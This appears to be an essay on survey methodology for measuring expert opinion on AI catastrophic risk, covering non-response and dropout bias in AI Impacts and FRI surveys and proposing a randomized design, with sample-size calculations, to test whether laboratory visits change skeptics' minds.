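Surveys avoid selection by laboratories and editors, but people still choose whether to answer. If those who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, the result has non-response bias. AI Impacts got responses from 17% of the AI researchers it contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023, so about five out of six did not answer.

Grace and colleagues tried to keep opinions from affecting who took part. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and they sent at least four reminders. In a trial, researchers who were offered $50 were substantially more likely to respond than those offered nothing, so Grace's team offered the payment to everyone. The payment should reduce bias by giving people without strong views a reason to take part, and the vague wording should reduce it by giving people with strong views less of a signal.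 Even so, 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering a question. They could look at three pages before they had to answer, and Grace notes that only the third mentioned extinction.

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. Scientific American describes critics who think that speculation about distant scenarios distracts people from discrimination, lost privacy and other present harms, and a researcher who agrees with them might not want to add to the survey's headlines. Both tendencies would make the reported risk too high. Grace's best defence is that the median was the same among people who had thought little about the subject, since they had little reason to take part for the sake of a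 cause.

Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. People in Asia were 84% as likely. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher risk estimates, so their lower participation made the overall risk look smaller. It is unclear whether low participation from industry raised or lowered the overall estimate, because company researchers may know more about the danger but also have more reason to play it down. Public information cannot show whether two researchers with similar careers differ in how worried they are.

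In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, one reader argued that the response rate was too low to support conclusions about what AI researchers think. Some leading medical journals, the reader pointed out, want response rates above 60%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how large the bias would have to be to matter. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If concerned researchers were *k* times as likely to answer as the others, then

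true odds = observed odds / *k*.

An observed share of 40% means odds of 2:3. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond (*k* = 3), the true odds are 2:9, and only about 18% of researchers are that worried. Christiano thought a threefold difference implausible because the invitation revealed so little. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold, and he expected something similar here. The true share would then be about 31% if concerned researchers were more likely to respond, or 50% if they were less likely.

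Christiano's range is reasonable, but it is still a guess, because nobody knows how the people who didn't respond would have answered. The critic's evidence that most researchers are less worried came from conversations with two computer science professors, who are also a selected sample, and a very small one. The critic also suggested inviting only about 4,000 people and paying each $100. A member of the survey team replied in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* that they had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate.

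The dispute matters less for changes over time, as Christiano pointed out, because a bias that stays the same affects every survey equally. But the bias may have changed. The response rate fell in the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts summarises in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The share of respondents who gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance was 51% that year, against about 47% in 2023 by the same calculation. If concerned researchers had become 1.2 times as likely to respond relative to everyone else, that alone would produce the rise. The surveys' growing fame could have had this effect, or it could have discouraged concerned and unconcerned researchers equally.

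An average across several groups can also give extra weight to the outlook of whichever group responds at the highest rate. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which response rates differed between groups. The survey included people from a conference on the theory of AI, who often doubted claims of easy progress, and people from conferences devoted to artificial general intelligence. AI Impacts' method of inviting published authors is fairer, but it doesn't make people with different outlooks equally willing to answer.

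### People who stopped answering

Some people start a survey but don't finish it. In 2023 this hardly mattered, since 95% of respondents finished. Grace worked out that even if those who dropped out had been the least worried, the median risk would still have been 5%. In 2022, however, only 73% finished, so dropouts could have biased the results much more.

Differences in who answered could have distorted one apparent fall in concern. Grace and colleagues asked all respondents how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. But only 559 of the 738 respondents answered that question in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If everyone who didn't answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the share that year was about 36%, and there was no fall.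 That assumption is extreme, but a milder version would explain part of the fall. If the people who didn't answer were instead more worried than those who did, the true fall was larger than it looked.

Dropout can also affect a matched panel, even though the panel compares only people who answered both times. About a third of the experts and superforecasters who joined FRI's LEAP panel are missing from its comparison of views on AI's impact. If the missing people were spread evenly between the two groups and none had changed their views, the experts' average rise of 0.20 levels would shrink to about 0.13. People who keep answering monthly questions about AI probably follow the subject more closely than those who stop, so the published change may be somewhat too large, but checking this would require answers from the people who left.

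### Participants chosen for their opinions

For its 2023 study, FRI deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly. Staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement referred the concerned participants. The gap between the groups is therefore wider than it would be between two informed people picked at random.

The effect on how much people changed their estimates is harder to judge. Someone whose worry was already fading was less likely to be referred as a concerned participant, which would favour people with settled views. Participants might also have hesitated to lower their estimates in front of colleagues and a funder who shared their concern, although six of the eleven lowered theirs. Regression to the mean, by contrast, would have made the changes larger.

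The skeptics were also unusual. FRI noticed that they spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and were better at answering email than the concerned group. Few people who think the subject is silly would have agreed to so much work. Even these diligent skeptics barely changed their views, so less interested ones would probably have changed theirs even less in response to the same arguments, though this is an inference about people who never took part.

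The people who chose to attend Nate Soares's talk at Harvard were clearly more worried about AI risk beforehand than others at the university. Kestin and Soares report that the median attendee put the risk at about 50% before the talk, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, although the two questions differed slightly. Nearly all of the attendees in their main analysis already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

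About 180 people attended, but only 89 gave estimates both before and after the talk. Another 40 gave estimates only beforehand, and some of them may have left because the talk did not convince them. If those 40 are counted as unchanged, the average rise falls from 6.4 percentage points to 4.4. The rise would disappear only if their estimates had dropped by about 14 points on average, so early departures are unlikely to explain all of it.

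Dropout is a smaller problem here than the choice to attend. The few skeptics in the audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, so they were probably more open to the idea than skeptics who stayed at home. A survey of the audience cannot measure how much more open they were. Kestin and Soares found that a person's estimate before the talk did not significantly predict whether it would change, but this may not mean that skeptics in general are as easy to persuade as anyone else.

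## How to test whether exposure changes minds

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by randomly choosing which skeptics a laboratory invites, then questioning all of them, including those who weren't invited or didn't go. The closest existing studies each did part of this. Field randomly assigned experts to read one of four texts, but they didn't try an AI system and he didn't question them again months later. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience before and after a talk, and Rosenberg and colleagues followed their skeptics for eight weeks, but neither study had a comparison group.

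### Whom to recruit and what to record

Researchers first need a written definition of a skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, who had given good written reasons, and who seemed collaborative. In 2023, when the question was about existential catastrophe, at least one of these skeptics started at 3%. The exact outcome being forecast matters a lot at such low probabilities. The median skeptic gave AI a 1% chance of killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, about ten times the group's median for existential catastrophe.

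A workable rule would be to recruit people who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 below 1% in two surveys a month apart. They must also be able to summarise the case for danger in terms that a concerned person accepts. The second survey excludes some people who gave an unusually low answer only once, and the summary shows that participants have considered the argument. Everyone who meets the rule stays in the study, whatever they say later.

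Before random assignment, each skeptic records her timeline for advanced AI, the impact she expects from it, her probability of catastrophe and the priority she would give the problem. She also estimates the chance of rapid progress and the risk of catastrophe with and without it, so that researchers can tell whether a change in her overall risk estimate comes from expecting faster progress or from thinking it more dangerous. She then lists events that would change her estimate and says how much each would change it.

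Asking about other disasters would also help. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about global catastrophes from any cause as well as those related to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert's estimates for 2100 were 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. If a visit to an AI laboratory also makes a skeptic double her estimate for an asteroid strike, she has probably become more pessimistic in general or started giving higher numbers, so the rise in her AI estimate is weak evidence that she has changed her mind about AI.

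Skeptics should answer with exact probabilities. The lowest answer Kestin and Soares offered was "under 5%", so someone who went from 0.1% to 4% would have appeared not to change their view. Asking people whether they changed their minds is also unreliable. When Isch and colleagues asked this of scientists who had worked with their opponents, one replied that it was "the wrong question to ask".

Averages can also mislead. If 99 skeptics stay at 0.1% and one jumps to 20%, the group's mean triples to 0.3% while its median stays the same. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) suggests looking at several points of the distribution when a few extreme values could dominate the average. A simpler main outcome, fixed in advance, would be the share of skeptics whose estimate at least triples. The researchers should also count those whose estimate falls to a third or less, because a visit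 might frighten some people and reassure others.

### Drawing lots for invitations

The study would then run as follows:

1. The researchers sort the skeptics by their main doubt, such as the pace of progress or the danger of powerful AI.
2. Within each of these groups they draw lots. Half the skeptics receive an invitation for a two-day visit now, and half go on a waiting list for a visit in just over a year.
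3. Everyone answers the original questions again one week, six months and one year after the first visits, including those who declined to go.
4. After the last survey, the laboratory invites the people on the waiting list.

Sorting people first keeps most of the skeptics about pace from ending up in one half by chance. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* recommends sorting whenever possible, since on average it makes the estimate at least as precise as it would be otherwise. The survey after a week captures the first reaction, and the later ones show whether it lasts. The waiting list gives uninvited people a reason to keep answering the surveys, though some may start reading about AI in preparation, or put off making up their minds until they have seen the laboratory.

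The researchers randomise the invitation because they cannot force anyone to visit. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this an encouragement design. Randomising makes the invited and uninvited groups comparable, but it does not do the same for invited skeptics who visit and those who stay at home, who may differ in ways that affect whether they change their minds.

In the discussion of selection, visits had no effect on the 1,000 imaginary skeptics, yet visitors were more than three times as likely as the others to become worried. Suppose a lottery invites half of these skeptics to visit, with 100 open skeptics and 400 firm ones in each half. In the invited half, 35 people visit, and 22% of them become more worried. But 38 people become more worried in each half as a whole, so comparing the halves correctly shows that visits had no effect.

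### From the invitation to the visit

The difference between everyone invited and everyone uninvited is the effect of the invitation. It understates the effect of a visit, because some invited people never went. The researchers can correct for this by dividing by the difference in visit rates:

effect on those who visit because invited = (share of invited who change − share of uninvited who change) / (share of invited who visit − share of uninvited who visit).

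Suppose that half of the invited skeptics visit and none of the uninvited ones do, and that 17.5% of the invited and 10% of the uninvited at least triple their estimates. The invitation should not affect people who don't visit, so the whole difference of 7.5 percentage points must come from the half who did. The effect of visiting is therefore 7.5 / 0.5, or 15 percentage points.

*Labour by Design* (2022) explains the method with a study that used the American draft lottery to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. The result applied only to men who served because of their lottery numbers. In a study where a laboratory invites skeptics to visit, the estimate would likewise apply only to those who visit because they were invited, and not to those who refuse every invitation.

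*Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) lists the assumptions behind such an estimate. The table applies them to a laboratory visit.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Chance alone decides who receives an invitation | The laboratory slips a famous critic into the invited half |
| The invitation makes people more likely to visit | Almost everyone declines |
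| Nobody visits only when uninvited | A contrarian rejects the official invitation but would have arranged his own visit |
| The invitation changes views only through the visit | A flattered skeptic reads about AI risk and then stays at home |
| One person's invitation does not affect another's views | Visitors tell colleagues on the waiting list what they saw |
| Everyone receives the same treatment | One guest sees the model fail and another sees it triumph |

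The fourth assumption was also a problem for the draft lottery. Some men might have left the country to avoid the draft, which could have changed their later earnings even if they never served. For laboratory visits, the waiting list reduces this problem because the researchers can send every skeptic the same letter and reading list, and use the lottery only to set the date of each visit.

The fifth assumption is harder to meet, since skeptics in the 2023 study expected that a change of view among their peers would sway them. If visitors persuade their uninvited colleagues, the invited and uninvited halves will look alike even though the visits changed minds. Researchers can instead draw lots for whole university departments, so that most conversations are among people who were all invited or all uninvited. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* notes that assigning whole groups usually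 gives a less precise answer than assigning the same number of people individually.

### Separating the model from the staff

If the effect were 15 points, the researchers still would not know what had changed the visitors' minds. To find out, they can use a two-by-two design, drawing lots again when the visitors arrive to decide whether each one sees a strong model or an older one, and whether they talk with staff about AI risk. The table shows invented results for the share of each group whose estimate at least triples.

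| | No staff conversation | Staff conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 20% |
| Strong model | 15% | 35% |

Without a conversation, the strong model adds 5 percentage points, which is the best measure of the effect of capability alone. With the older model, the conversation adds 10 points. If the two effects simply added up, the last group would reach 25%, but it reaches 35%. The extra 10 points are an interaction, meaning that each part of the visit has more effect when combined with the other. Staff may have helped visitors understand what they had seen, or visitors may have been easier to persuade while they were astonished. The researchers can't determine which from these four figures.

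The model could also change visitors' views by discussing AI risk with them, so they should avoid that topic and test the model on their own problems in mathematics, programming or whatever they know best. They should choose these problems before the second draw, so that both models get equally hard ones.

Visitors should not know which model they have, but many will guess. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people debating an AI recognised it about three times in four. Those who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with it than those who believed they were facing a person. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and people may have decided that their opponent was an AI because of how the debate had gone. Telling a skeptic that she is using a secret new model might likewise change her answers, whatever the model can do. The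 researchers should use the same screen and instructions for both models and ask visitors afterwards which one they think they had.

The conversation with staff also combines the arguments with the people who make them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* addresses a similar question, whether an AI that talks people out of conspiracy theories succeeds because of its facts or because people trust a machine. Belief in conspiracies fell even when people thought the AI was human. A laboratory study could have an outsider present the staff's arguments to some of the visitors. If the outsider has as much effect, the staff's sincerity and shared conviction probably matter little.

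### Hosts and honest answers

The company has to supply the strong model, but it should not run the study. A university could host the visits, and a skeptic and a concerned researcher could jointly write the questions and choose which staff take part. The company would not see individual answers or have a say in what the researchers publish. Everyone would receive the same payment whatever they concluded.

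Guests may still want to please their hosts. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure, and Kestin and Soares showed that researchers can link a person's answers before and after an event without collecting names. In a year-long study, an independent survey company could hold the codes that link each skeptic's answers and send the later questionnaires without mentioning the visit.

Researchers can also measure how much visitors adjust their answers to please their hosts. They could tell a random half of the visitors that the hosts will read their answers, and the other half that only the survey company will. If the first half report more worry, some of the effect is politeness. Politeness could also lower reported worry, since guests of a company that wants to seem careful might say they are less worried than they are, and the same test would detect this.

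### How many skeptics the study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, called 80% power, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ is the share of uninvited skeptics who change their views and *p*₂ the share of invited ones, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

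The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose that 10% of skeptics would change their views anyway and 25% would do so after a visit. If everyone invited attends, then

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.15² = about 97 per group.

If only half attend, the share of invited skeptics who change is 17.5%, halfway between 10% and 25%. That halves the difference to detect, so the formula gives about 327 people per group. At the 7% visit rate of the imaginary 1,000 skeptics, each group would need more than 13,000.

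It is therefore worth asking people before the draw whether they would come, and entering only those who say yes. If 80% of those invited attend, about 143 people per group are enough. But the result will apply only to skeptics who are willing to visit, who may be more open-minded than the rest. The researchers could send the same surveys to the unwilling skeptics, to see how different their views are and how much those views change without a visit.

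Three things can increase the required sample. If a fifth of the participants stop answering within the year, the groups of 327 must start with about 409 people each, and recruiting the extra people does not correct any bias the dropouts cause. In a year of alarming news, 20% of skeptics might change their views without a visit, and detecting the same 15-point effect with half attending would then take about 500 people per group. Colleagues who enter the draw together also tend to think alike. If each department supplies five skeptics and the correlation between colleagues' outcomes is 0.1, the usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4.

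Recruiting 818 skeptics for two groups of 409 would mean contacting roughly 19,000 experts, about as many as AI Impacts approached for its 2023 survey. This estimate uses the rates from Field's survey, in which about a tenth of the experts he contacted took part and 43% of participants agreed that the catastrophic risks of AI are generally overstated. The real number would be higher, because not everyone who thinks the risks are overstated puts them below 1%, and agreeing to travel is a bigger commitment than answering questions.

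In the two-by-two comparison, detecting a difference between 10% of all users of the older model and 25% of all users of the strong one requires about 194 visitors, or 388 invitations if half accept. Detecting an interaction of the same size would require roughly four times as many visitors, because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half the people.

With groups of about 22, as in Field's experiment, a study with a yes-or-no outcome could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reached about 45%. A small study can describe how skeptics react and test the questionnaire, but finding no effect would be weak evidence that exposure doesn't change minds.

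### Comparing reactions with earlier promises

A lottery can show whether a visit changed people's estimates, but not whether they changed them as much as they thought they should. Researchers can check this with a consistency test. They ask each skeptic for her probability of catastrophe if a stated milestone is reached, then compare her new estimate with her earlier answer once it is reached.

Suppose a skeptic gives the median answers from the 2023 study about dangerous capabilities. She puts the risk at 0.1%, and says it would be 1% if evaluators found that AI could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In 2028 evaluators find this, and she now answers 0.3%. Her estimate has tripled, but she had predicted a tenfold rise. She has moved 22% of the predicted distance in percentage points, or 48% on a logarithmic scale. Because these figures differ so much, the researchers should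 choose the scale before the milestone is reached.

The test also applies if the milestone never comes. The skeptic thought it only 1% likely, so without it her estimate of the risk should fall from 0.1% to about 0.09%, a change too small to measure in a survey. The researchers therefore also need milestones that skeptics consider fairly likely, so that estimates should change measurably whether or not the milestone is reached.

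A gap between the promise and the new estimate can have innocent explanations:

- **A milder event than she pictured.** Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who doubts the danger may assume a "yes" will be true only in a technical sense, while a concerned person pictures an AI resisting a powerful government. Asking her beforehand to describe the event she has in mind would help.
- **A different reading of the question.** She may have considered only the effect of the event itself, or also what it would reveal about the world. New AI regulation might reduce the risk, for example, but governments might pass it only because AI had become alarming. The question should say which reading is meant.
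- **Other news.** A better method for controlling AI may have appeared in the meantime.
- **Several milestones at once.** Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what people would think if several of their events happened, so their participants made no promise that covers such a case.
- **An early reaction.** She may have raised her estimate when the milestone began to look likely. The researchers should compare her final answer with her first one as well as her latest.
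- **A hasty promise.** After an hour's thought, she might have given a different conditional forecast from the one she gave in ten minutes.

Some events nearly meet a forecasting question's criteria. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A panellist could reasonably react to this order almost as strongly as to one that counted, and a strict consistency test would wrongly record her as changing her mind for no reason.

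The best approach is to test many skeptics on many milestones, and to ask them every six months before the milestones are reached what they would believe about long-term risk if each one were. Changes in these conditional forecasts show how much people's answers vary without the event. If the gaps between their forecasts and their actual views after the milestones are no larger than those changes and go in both directions, the skeptics are probably just imprecise. If nearly everyone's views move less than they predicted, innocent explanations become less plausible, although a single piece of reassuring news could still affect everyone at once.

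### Surveys around model releases

Surveying a standing panel of skeptics before and after important model releases would be cheaper than a laboratory study, which would be expensive and which companies might refuse to join. Companies don't announce every release in advance, so a random tenth of the panel could answer each week. With 1,000 panellists, about 100 people would answer in the week before a release and another 100 in the week after. That is just enough to detect a rise from 10% to 25% in the share whose risk estimates have tripled since they joined.

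Randomizing when people answer makes those who respond before and after a release comparable, but it doesn't rule out the effects of other events that week. The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth wave closed on 10 June 2026, two days before the US government's order restricting the models. If half the panel had answered before the order and half after it, a rise in worry could have come from the models' abilities or from seeing the government restrict them.

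News can even make exposure appear to have the opposite effect. The concerned group studied by Rosenberg and colleagues became less worried in the weeks after GPT-4's release, partly because of how policymakers and the public responded. If a survey had recorded only the numbers, readers might have concluded that the better model itself reassured people.

A model can also affect opinion before its release. Some of the panellists who expected early government restrictions cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. A survey that treated release day as the start of exposure would include their worry in the baseline and underestimate the model's effect.

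Researchers can reduce these problems by averaging over many releases and comparing them with ordinary weeks, so that unrelated news should largely cancel out. But press coverage and political reactions follow almost every major release, so the average would still mix their effects with the model's.

On release day, the researchers could give a random half of the panel free access to the new model. Suppose that 60% of this group use it for at least ten hours, while 20% of the others pay for it and use it that much. If 14% of the first group and 10% of the second triple their risk estimates, dividing the 4-point difference by the 40-point difference in heavy use (4 / 0.4) gives an effect of 10 percentage points among people who used the model heavily only because it was free. Both groups hear the same news, so the news cannot explain the difference. However, the calculation attributes the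 whole difference to heavy use, so it could be wrong if the free offer also led people to try the model for an hour or two and this changed their estimates.

### What would count for and against an effect

The strongest evidence that seeing capability changes skeptics' minds would be a clear difference between invited and uninvited skeptics that lasted a year. The strong model would also have to raise estimates of catastrophe more than the older one did, even among visitors who never discussed AI risk with staff. Visitors' estimates for unrelated disasters should stay roughly the same, and they should report as much worry to the survey company as to the hosts. If the staff conversation changed estimates but the choice of model made no difference, the visits would have changed minds through persuasion. If only timelines changed, skeptics would have learned that AI was more advanced than they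 thought without becoming more worried.

A finding of no difference would be evidence against an effect only if the study was large enough. If 10% of the skeptics in each group of 327 tripled their estimates, and half of those invited attended, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a visit would run from about −9 to +9 percentage points. That would be good evidence against the 15-point effect the researchers were looking for, but a visit might still change the minds of one skeptic in twenty.
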